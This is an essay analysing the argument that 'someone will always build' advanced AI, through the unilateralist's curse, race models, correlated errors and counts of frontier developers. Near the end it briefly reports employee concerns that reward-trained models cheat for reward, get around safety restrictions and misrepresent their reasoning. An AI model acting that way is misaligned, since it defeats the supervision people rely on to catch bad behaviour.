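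A nuclear standoff is different, Tan argues, because a state that can credibly retaliate can wait and survive. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero, and the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking first. The more destructive the war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state doesn't deploy, its rival will. Tan defends this by saying that his model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can be stable. But if the rival might hold back, a larger catastrophe does deter deployment unless each state is nearly sure that the other will go ahead. With D at 100 and the prize at 30, a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to do so. With D at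 1,000, the threshold rises to 93%.

Tan's result therefore assumes a two-player version of the claim that someone else will build advanced AI. It explains why a state that is certain its rival will build would ignore the danger, but gives no reason for that certainty. It also shows that two actors are enough for a race, and Tan expects the cancellation to hold for any larger number.

Better information has mixed effects in such a race. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was years from AGI, the leading state could be careful. If it showed that the rival was about to deploy, the state that was behind might rush out an unsafe system first. Tan prefers remedies that change the payoffs. In the example with D at 100, either guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize or making the leader liable for an extra 200 if its system failed would raise the threshold for deploying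 from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which the two states together gain. He concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe in advance.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that the world survives, would not slow the race, because the prize would be just as large. Amodei's change of position counts somewhat against this, since he cited the attack involving Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. But most of his proposals depend on others agreeing to slow down too, which is what a participant in Tan's race would ask for.

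### Is this the curse?

Tan next supposes that each side believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an added attraction, which he calls the saviour premium: it replaces the rival's higher risk of catastrophe with one's own lower risk. With no prize for the follower, a state now deploys when the prize is worth more than

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

where π_self and π_rival are the chances of success that it assigns to its own system and to its rival's. Suppose a state gives itself 80% and its rival 70%. With D at 100, the threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. With D at 200 it is negative, so the state would deploy a system that was worthless to it just to stop the rival from deploying. In this version a larger catastrophe speeds up the race, and the actors who worry most about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

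Tan's equation does not fit Bostrom and colleagues' definition of the unilateralist's curse, although Tan writes that it formalises the curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the actors care only about the common good, and the project has the same value whoever launches it. In Tan's equation the winner gets a prize, and what matters is who goes first. The equation has no term for the number of actors or the spread of their errors, so it can't show, as the 2016 model does, that mistaken launches become more likely as actors are added.

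The label still partly fits. The saviour premium does not depend on the prize, so it would affect a pure altruist too. It also rests on beliefs that cannot all be true, because two rivals cannot each be safer than the other. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as having each justified speeding up by claiming greater competence at safety. Among several such rivals, other things equal, the one that most overrates its own relative safety has the lowest threshold and moves first. As in the curse, the most favourable estimate determines the outcome, but here the actors are estimating their own advantage over the others. One of them may be right, in which case its going first makes everyone safer, provided a rival would otherwise have deployed.

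Suppose outside evaluators, of the kind Amodei proposed, established that both sides had the same 80% chance of success. The saviour premium would disappear and, with D at 100, the threshold would rise from zero back to 12.5. That is still far below 62.5, the point at which the two states together gain, so evidence could correct the error without ending the rivalry.

### A race or a disagreement

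People who follow AI closely dispute whether its developers are in a race. On one view, developers mostly disagree with their critics about facts and values. They may think extinction less likely, or care more about longer lives and greater wealth. They would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have a reason to be careful, and they would get much of the benefit whoever built the technology. Export controls and regulation may even hold AI back too much, since the politicians who impose them get the credit while the whole world bears the losses. If this view is right, developers wouldn't want limits on everyone, so they wouldn't lobby for them.

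The opposing view is that developers take risks they would avoid without competitors. A company whose models are a few months behind may have to sell access at a loss while its rivals earn large margins. Its survival can therefore depend on leading, while each company adds only a little to the danger its rivals already create. If a rival is running a 10% risk of catastrophe, a company that runs a 12% risk to win may count only the extra two points. The rival can then treat 12% as the new baseline. The least worried developer makes this worse by raising the baseline for everyone else.

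The two views are closer than they first appear. People who see a race generally think that many developers would like a year or two for safety work before deploying the most powerful systems, not that developers want a permanent ban. People who see a disagreement accept that competition speeds AI up, but deny that the current pace is much faster than would be best for society.

Tan's model weakens the argument that developers will be careful because they would die too. Fear of a shared catastrophe restrains a developer only if holding back would make the catastrophe less likely. Even a developer that gives full weight to its own losses ignores everyone else's. In Tan's two-state model, each state ignores half the harm. A company's leaders, a handful among eight billion people, would ignore nearly all of it unless they also cared about other people. The disagreement view explains motives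 better, because a developer that thinks catastrophe very unlikely would hurry even if it had no rivals.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asks whether going fast is in the racers' own interest. She separates what people are doing from what their incentives reward. For example, chess champions playing aggressive chess in a room where all the prizes are for checkers are not in a chess tournament. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. People cite the race to justify imposing large risks on others and not trying to coordinate with rivals they assume nothing could stop. Both justifications depend on developers having the incentives of a race, and many people moving fast doesn't show that those incentives exist.

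She had made a similar case in a 2023 essay for Time, where she argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. In her view, whether sprinting makes sense depends partly on how much safer it is to go slower, how bad it is to finish second, and how others respond.

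Tan and Grace differ mainly in their answers to those questions. Tan assumes that second place is nearly worthless. He also assumes that research time makes AGI safer, but in his main case both sides have the same chance of success when they deploy, so a state gains no safety by waiting. If a state could instead deploy now with a 70% chance of success or let its rival deploy later with an 80% chance, the saviour premium would become a penalty for rushing. The prize would have to be worth about 29 to justify going first with D at 100, and about 157 with D at 1,000. Fear of catastrophe would again hold each side back, even if both were sure that somebody would eventually deploy.

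If Grace is right, many of the people now racing have misjudged their own interests, and evidence about how much a delay would improve safety could persuade them to slow down. Such evidence could not persuade them if being first were worth the risk.

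## Whether the curse makes inevitability true by construction

Mistaken optimism, rivalry, clashing interests and ill intent can each lead a capable actor to go ahead. The many-actors premise works with any of them. In its strongest form it needs only that every actor has some chance of proceeding, for whatever reason:

1. Many actors are capable of carrying out the project.
2. Each of them has some chance of going ahead.
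3. Those chances are independent of one another.
4. They do not shrink as actors are added or as time passes.
5. Nothing stops an actor who tries.
6. Therefore somebody will almost surely go ahead.

The argument is valid in the limit. Suppose each of N actors has at least a probability q of going ahead. The probability that any one of them holds back is then at most 1 − q, and the probability that they all do is at most (1 − q)^N, which falls toward zero as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues proved the special case in which q comes from honest misjudgement. Their theorem supports the premise that people might otherwise resist most, which is that even a conscientious actor has some chance of launching a harmful project.

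The curse makes a launch inevitable by construction only if there is an unlimited supply of independent actors whose chances of launching never fall. Those assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion. Whether a launch is inevitable for a real technology depends on how closely the real actors fit them.

### How many is many

When q is small, the chance of a launch depends almost entirely on N multiplied by q. A product of 1 gives a chance of about 63%, and a product of about 3 gives 95%. For a project with a true value of −2, each actor has a 2.3% chance of launching it by mistake, so with ten actors the product is 0.23 and the chance of a launch is 21%. Reaching 95% would take 131 actors, so the limit as N grows is a poor guide to what happens with ten developers.

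The argument also requires each actor's chance of going ahead to stay above some minimum. Suppose, with invented figures, that the actor most likely to go ahead has a 10% chance, the next has 5%, and each further actor has half the chance of the one before. The probability that at least one goes ahead never exceeds about 19%, even with infinitely many such actors. An extra actor that is barely able or barely willing to carry out the project adds very little to that probability.

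Real populations of actors may also be skewed the other way. In discussing who should vote on a project, Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack the ability to carry it out only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. The actors who remain capable are then disproportionately optimists, so treating them as a random sample of opinion would understate the danger. A newcomer who spends heavily to become capable has probably also half decided to go ahead.

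### Errors that actors share

The formula 1 − F(−V*)^N multiplies the actors' chances of holding back, which is correct only if their errors are independent. In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues accept that real actors' information is probably not independent. Dependence between the errors can change the result substantially.

Suppose that half the variance of each actor's error is common to all of them. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Each estimate is then V* plus a shared error, S, plus an error of the actor's own, and both errors have a standard deviation of about 0.71. Taken alone, each actor is exactly as error-prone as before. For any given value of S, the remaining errors are independent, so the original formula applies. The overall chance of a launch is an average over all the values that S could take:

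P = 1 − average of F((−V* − S) / 0.71)^N

Here F is the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. With ten actors and a V* of −1, the calculation goes as follows:

- If S is 0, each actor holds back with a probability of 92%, all ten hold back 44% of the time, and the chance of a launch is 56%.
- If S is +0.71, so that everyone is somewhat too optimistic, each holds back with a probability of 66% and the chance of a launch is 98%.
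- If S is −0.71, each holds back with a probability of 99% and the chance of a launch is 8%.

Averaged over the whole bell curve, the chance that at least one of the ten actors goes ahead is about 54%, compared with 82% if their errors are independent. If the actors share their errors completely, all ten reach the same estimate, and the chance is 16%, the same as for one actor.

| True value V* | Actors | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Errors fully shared |
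|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| −1 | 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| −2 | 10 | 21% | 13% | 2% |
| −2 | 100 | 90% | 38% | 2% |

With partial sharing, the chance of a launch still approaches certainty as N grows, but more slowly. At −2, an even chance of a launch takes about 260 actors if they share half the variance, compared with 31 if they share none. Only complete sharing stops the chance from growing with N.

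Shared errors make it less likely that anyone launches a harmful project, but more likely that everyone is wrong together. With independent errors and a V* of −1, the chance that all ten actors favour the project is about one in a hundred million. If they share half the variance, it is about one in 200, and if they share all of it, 16%. When all ten favour the project, nobody objects, a vote would approve it, and talking one developer out of it would not stop the others. If AI developers draw on the same staff and methods, as Borretti describes, it is a mistake to count them as independent judges, but their agreement that the work is worthwhile is also weaker evidence than it looks.

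### One decision or a hundred

People who call AI inevitable usually picture a decision that recurs every year until someone goes ahead, but the formula covers a single decision. Suppose ten actors face, for ten years, a project whose true value is −2. If each makes a fresh estimate every year, there are a hundred independent chances of a mistake, and the probability of a launch is 90%. If each keeps its first estimate, the probability stays at 21%, the same as for a single year.

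Keeping the first estimate is closer to how a stable organisation judges an unchanged project. Next year it will have mostly the same people, assumptions and evidence, so its next estimate will resemble its last. New evidence should also correct mistakes. Suppose that every year each actor receives a new, independent piece of evidence as good as its first, and averages everything it has. Its error shrinks each year, and the chance that any of the ten actors ever sees a positive value is at most about 23%, so ten years of waiting add at most about two percentage points.

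Even a little instability in the actors' estimates greatly raises the chance of a launch, though. If nine-tenths of the variance in each actor's error persists and the actor redraws the other tenth every year, the chance over ten years is about 45%. If half persists, it is about 76%. Instability makes a launch more likely because an actor can reconsider holding back every year but cannot undo a launch.

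Organisations also change course for reasons unrelated to evidence about harm, such as a new owner, a shortage of money or a rival's success. Rotblat, for example, began to confide in colleagues because war had broken out. Falling costs may also let in new actors, each with a fresh estimate. Over a long period, time may matter mainly because it increases N. Anyone who argues that time makes AI inevitable should therefore explain where the new actors or new reasons will come from.

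### What could stop an actor who tries

Armstrong accepts the curse in theory but argues that society often limits its effects. He notes that most cities could probably afford to cool the planet with sulfates, but a single city seems very unlikely to do so over the rest of the world's objections. Countries tend to negotiate such matters at length, and in doing so they share information that would correct the most optimistic estimate.

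Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. He thinks she should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though many others are screening molecules too and the curse might seem to be a reason to hold back, because later stages of drug development exist to find harmful side effects. Similarly, most entrepreneurs with unpopular ideas are probably wrong, but a market economy benefits when they try them.

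Institutions of this kind reduce each actor's chance of actually launching. If they stop nine attempts in ten, then with ten independent actors and a V* of −1, the probability that a harmful project gets through falls from 82% to 15%. That probability still rises toward certainty as N grows, unless the institutions stop every attempt, but getting close to certainty may take far more actors than exist.

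Armstrong identifies three situations in which this protection is weak. The first is a small risk of an extreme disaster. He cites experiments that alter flu viruses to study how they spread, which the researchers defended by pointing to internal reviews and to reviewers whose priorities resembled their own. The second is poor regulation, as in the 1920s, when governments could not catch the harm from lead in petrol. The third is a new technology that nobody has yet regulated. He wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of that time, would combine all three. His argument therefore weakens the claim of inevitability for technology in general more than for advanced AI.

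National laws may also just move the problem. Bostrom and colleagues observe that where no international rule exists, deferring to national law creates a new unilateralist situation between countries, because the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If a company can relocate, the relevant number of actors is then the number of governments willing to host it.

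*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is harder to restrain than anything before it. It compares AI with past arms control successes on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on every one. In its account, the decisive obstacle is that the same systems serve the economy and the military, so a country could not give up military AI without sacrificing productivity. It treats drone warfare as a warning, because years of international talks did nothing to prevent explosive growth in drone use once war created pressure for it.

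The dual-use point is strong. The drone evidence shows that talks fail without enforcement, at least among countries at war, where any restraint is hard to achieve. Even if the comparison is right, it shows only that an agreement would be difficult to reach. That isn't enough to establish inevitability, because barriers that stop most attempts still matter a great deal when there are only ten actors.

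### How the belief changes the chances

Each actor's chance of going ahead depends on what it expects the others to do, but the argument treats that chance as a constant.

For actors who care only about the common good, knowing that others could act is a reason for caution. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious they should be in an example where projects' true values and the errors in estimating them both follow the standard bell curve. A lone actor should launch if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. At a V* of −2, four actors following this rule would have about a 0.5% chance of a mistaken launch, compared with 9% if they ignored it. Premise 4 therefore fails for actors who understand the curse, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also shows.

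For rivals, the same knowledge has the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten actors has a 2% chance of going ahead if it expects the rest to hold back and a 30% chance if it expects somebody to proceed. The chance of a launch is then 18% if they all expect restraint and 97% if they all expect a launch. Either expectation would usually prove correct, so a forecaster who predicted a launch could have an excellent record even though the opposite forecast would also usually have come true.

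The two states in Tan's model are in a similar position if each believes that the other might hold back. They both hold back if they trust each other and both deploy if they don't. Tan finds it puzzling that the United States and China are accelerating, because standard investment theory predicts delay when a technology is so uncertain, and he offers his race model as the explanation. But two states that would have preferred to wait will also accelerate if each expects the other to, so the fact that both are accelerating can't show that they had to.

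The idea that competition will force advanced AI into existence goes back to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). In 1983 he claimed that a technological singularity, a point beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life, was inevitable. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he added that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines, because there was so much to gain. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. The competition Vinge described therefore depends partly on people accepting his forecast, since those who think the technology will never exist have no reason to race to build it.

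Other writers describe the same effect in politics. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of being overtaken could set off an arms race, and notes that the narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. The essays in *Myth, Power, and Agency* identify a self-fulfilling prophecy of inevitability in military AI.

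The belief can also remove the barriers that might have stopped a launch. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the largest technology companies promote the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes lobbyists using the race to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws. The article objects that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the idea that another company will succeed if one fails gives governments an excuse not to act. These accounts document who uses the argument and for what purpose, but they don't measure how many decisions it changed. Companies that oppose regulation would presumably have found other arguments.

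The belief that advanced AI is inevitable can attract money, staff and political support, but it can't make a technology feasible. It can also be self-defeating if people who expect AI to arrive become alarmed enough to restrain its development.

### Do people accept what they think is certain?

Psychologists have tested whether perceived inevitability changes attitudes, using speed limits and elections rather than AI. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. Some also read that the government had decided on lower limits that would definitely take effect. Others read that the limits would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely.

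Students who thought a new law's limits were certain viewed them more favourably than students who read nothing about the law, while those who thought the limits were only probable viewed them less favourably. The differences came from frequent drivers, who had something to lose.

The experimenters then ran a larger study with 258 American adults and a ban on using a phone while driving. To check that people weren't simply inferring from the government's confidence that the ban was sensible, they told half the participants that it applied to India. Participants who thought a US ban was certain to take effect attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel. Those told there was a small chance that officials would reject it attached more importance, about as much as those told the chance was reasonable, so even a small chance was enough to produce this effect. The ban in India produced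 neither effect.

The groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second, and several results only just reached statistical significance. Laurin and colleagues also caution that some restrictions may be too abhorrent for people to rationalise, however certain those restrictions are. Other research found a similar effect, however. In an experiment before the 2000 presidential election, reported in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* (2002), Kay and two other psychologists changed how likely 288 people thought Bush or Gore was to win. People found an outcome more desirable when they thought it more likely, but only if they were emotionally invested in the result.

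Laurin later reported three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it took effect than in the days before. The same happened in Ontario with a limited smoking ban and in the United States with Donald Trump's presidency.

If these findings carry over to AI, people who think advanced AI is certain will tend to see its good side, while people who think it is very likely but avoidable will tend to resist it. The difference between 99% and 100% would then matter far more in politics than in forecasting. But the same tendency would also make people more accepting of restrictions on AI once they became law. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Laurin as concluding that polls about a proposed measure will overestimate the opposition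 to it once it is in force.

Public opinion suggests that people can expect advanced AI without accepting it on its makers' terms. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Most did not support developing human-level AI until its makers could prove it safe and controllable. The institute's detailed analysis (2025) found that very few people thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never arrive. Nearly three-quarters nonetheless supported slow, heavily regulated development.

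The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and a single survey cannot show whether more respondents would have favoured a ban if they had thought AI avoidable. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that people who expect advanced AI must give up on controlling it.

### A claim that nothing could refute

The claim that "someone will always build it" sets no date and no limit on who might do the building, so it can be confirmed but never refuted. It would come true if somebody built superintelligence next year, but if nobody had built it in fifty years, a believer could still point to the fifty-first year or to an actor nobody had counted. Such an actor is plausible, since a magazine once worked out the hydrogen bomb's design. The claim could still be true, but years of successful restraint would never count against it, and it can't help anyone decide what to do this decade.

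Dated forecasts are riskier because they can be proved wrong once the date passes. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that, by 2025 at the latest, the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". That year has passed and progress is fast but still finite, so Adams was wrong.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also gives a date, predicting that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. But he bases it on a law under which each technology eventually levels off and a steeper one takes over. Any plateau before then can be explained as the gap between two technologies, so little that happens by that date would be evidence against the law.

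Fisher and Severini separate writers who call a transformation by AI inevitable from writers who call it likely. They place Bostrom in the second group because his 2009 forecast was conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being technically possible. Evidence could bear on both conditions.

A refutable version of the many-actors premise would specify the project, who counts as an actor, the deadline, what the other actors are doing, and a probability. For example, someone might claim a 90% chance that by the end of 2032 an organisation outside the United States will have built a system that does most office work as well as a person, even if every American developer stops training larger models in 2027. Suppose a critic puts the chance at 50%. If the American developers stop and the deadline passes with no such system, the odds shift in the critic's favour by a factor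 of five.

If the Americans don't stop, events will not test the claim directly, so the evidence has to come from how far behind the other developers are and how much they depend on the leaders' published methods, chips and models. Borretti's n-inevitability includes a date but not the condition that the Americans stop, which matters most to a company deciding whether to hold back.

### What a launch would show about the project

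Even if a launch were certain, that would not be evidence that launching was good. In the model, at least one of a hundred independent actors will almost certainly launch a project with a value of −1, and launching it does not change that value.

The more actors there are, the weaker the evidence a launch gives that the project is good. Suppose a project is equally likely to have a value of +1 or −1. If only one actor could launch it and does, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 84%. If any of ten actors could launch it and at least one does, the chance is only 55%, because someone would probably have launched a bad project too. With a hundred actors it is 50%, the same as before the launch.

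Restraint would be much more informative. If ten actors with independent errors each followed their own estimate and all held back, the odds that the project was harmful would be more than ten million to one. If they shared all their errors, the odds would be only about five to one, because ten identical judgements provide no more evidence than one.

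## How many AI developers could go ahead, and how independently they decide

The chance that somebody builds advanced AI depends on how many developers could do it and how much their judgements overlap. Borretti counted two frontier companies, while Amodei wrote of "a sizable number of actors". Under the formula for the curse, if the project's true value is −2, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 5% with two independent actors and 24% with twelve. If the value is −1, the chance is 29% with two and 87% with twelve.

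Either count can be right, depending on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as capable.

### Five companies with the most computing power

Computing power is a useful starting point, because developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train AI models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100s, a widely used processor from the chip designer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the method, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

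| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI does not know exactly how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and the rest of the business. Even so, the largest of the five probably had less than three times as much computing power as the smallest. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023.

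The companies' models also have similar ratings. On Arena, a website, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 rating points of one another there, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A 25-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time.

In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as long stuck in a second tier below OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX had just released Grok 4.6, which scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely watched index. Borretti's count of two fits the older hierarchy, and five is closer for late 2026. Meta was in the second tier while using nearly as much computing power as Anthropic, so computing power alone doesn't make a leading developer.

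### The developers close behind

Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI lists four Chinese developers with scores near that level:

- Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026.
- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in the same month.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, also in April.
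- DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025.

American models had reached similar scores about five to eight months earlier. This estimate is rough because the true value of a score could easily be three points lower or seven points higher, and the best American score rose by only eight or nine points between August and April. But it agrees with the longer record, in which Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

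That makes nine developers within about a year of the frontier. A broader count would include hardware owners that could try to join them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not among the five developers in the table, but they could redirect some of their chips. A reasonable count for late 2026 is therefore about twelve, though some of them would have to hire many more researchers first.

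Counts of models give much larger numbers. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips perform. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass that level by the end of 2028. But one company can train many models, and the fixed threshold falls further below the frontier as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, already took about fifty times the threshold to train.

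### What brings more developers in

Over time, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much, yet the two models' scores on the index are within two points of each other. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

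Developers that follow a leader have some advantages over it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments rather than on final training runs. A follower can skip many experiments once a leader has shown what works. It may also be able to train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Catching up with a leader is therefore cheaper than replacing one. If the American developers stopped, the followers would lose both advantages once they caught up, and would have to pay for the next round of discoveries themselves. A short lag shows that others would soon have today's capabilities, but not that they would develop more advanced ones "nearly as fast", as Amodei claimed in January.

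Open-weight models bring in many more actors. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That may understate the gap, which averaged eight points on Epoch's capabilities index. This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag also depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated computer networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was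 probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

| What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI, October 2025) | About 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (AISI, models of January–September 2025) | 6–10 months |
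| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (AISI, mid-2026) | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank and Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly, but each change is small compared with the uncertainty.

A dozen organisations can train a model near the frontier, but far more people can use one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the frontier models of a year earlier or less. In October 2026 its researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. An enormous number of people could afford that, and Bostrom's rare malicious actors become a serious danger when so many people are able to act.

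The decision to publish a model's weights also fits the curse better than the decision to train one. Any one developer can publish, and nobody can undo it. AISI points out that people can copy the files and remove the safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. If four developers have similar models and three keep theirs closed, the fourth can still make similar capabilities public by publishing its own.

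### What keeps the front small

Building the best AI model gets more expensive each year, even though matching the previous year's best gets cheaper. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's electricity use grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

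Few organisations can raise that much money. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. So the number of developers one year behind the frontier can grow over time while the number at the frontier stays about the same.

Chips limit the number of developers less than money does. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* covers the world's supply in January 2026, which came from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. That supply would have been enough for about twelve developers the size of Anthropic. In practice, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the laboratories at Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%.

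So more than half was elsewhere, much of it serving cloud customers and recommendation systems. Supply is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so by a strict definition neither is a capable actor, because each needs a supplier's consent. *Five Little Pigs*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, lists Anthropic's arrangements, which include an agreement with SpaceX worth nearly $45 billion over three years, up to a million of Google's chips, and up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. All three suppliers sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. Any one of them could disrupt Anthropic's work by refusing to renew, but Anthropic could probably go to another, and each supplier makes money by renting to it.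 The suppliers would be a real check only if they refused together or a government told them to refuse.

### How each founder makes the premise truer

There are so many developers partly because people believed somebody would build AI anyway. Altman helped found OpenAI after arguing that someone other than Google should be first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company still argues that powerful AI is coming regardless. Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. Without these three companies, the table of the largest developers would contain only Google and Meta.

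Each founder can truthfully say that one more company makes little difference, but the differences add up. Suppose that the true value of building a system is −1 and that actors' errors are independent. The chance of a mistaken launch rises as founders join one at a time:

| Number of companies | Chance of a launch | Added by the newest company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | – |
| 2 | 29% | 13 points |
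| 3 | 40% | 11 points |
| 4 | 50% | 9 points |
| 5 | 58% | 8 points |

Together, four founders raise the chance by 42 percentage points, although none adds more than 13. Each company adds less than the one before, so the argument for joining becomes more persuasive with each company that joins.

The table probably overstates what a new company adds. A founder who leaves with a team of researchers weakens the company they came from, at least for a while, and people who worked together will share many assumptions. New companies may also differ in how carefully they build, and their founders usually emphasise this difference. But the premise that there are already too many builders for one to matter cannot be independent evidence for founding a company when earlier founders used it to justify starting theirs.

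### How independently they decide

Developers learn about the dangers from similar experiences. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 24 November, that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. She drew on more than two dozen sources.

According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the employees described two problems. Models trained by trial and reward become better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Some advanced models also conceal or misrepresent their reasoning, which researchers had relied on reading to catch bad behaviour. If several companies count on the same method of supervision and it fails, they will all have been too optimistic for the same reason.

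People with similar evidence still reach different conclusions. Some employees thought the companies could solve the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. These disagreements exist within both companies, so what each one does depends partly on which employees its leaders listen to.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redaction suggests that Anthropic expects its rivals to imitate what they can see. Such secrecy can slow imitation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the evidence, which makes it harder for developers to correct one another's mistakes.

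Investments and supply deals also link the companies. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, rent it chips, and compete with it. An investor with shares in several developers has a reason to want all of them to continue, and perhaps less reason to want them to race.

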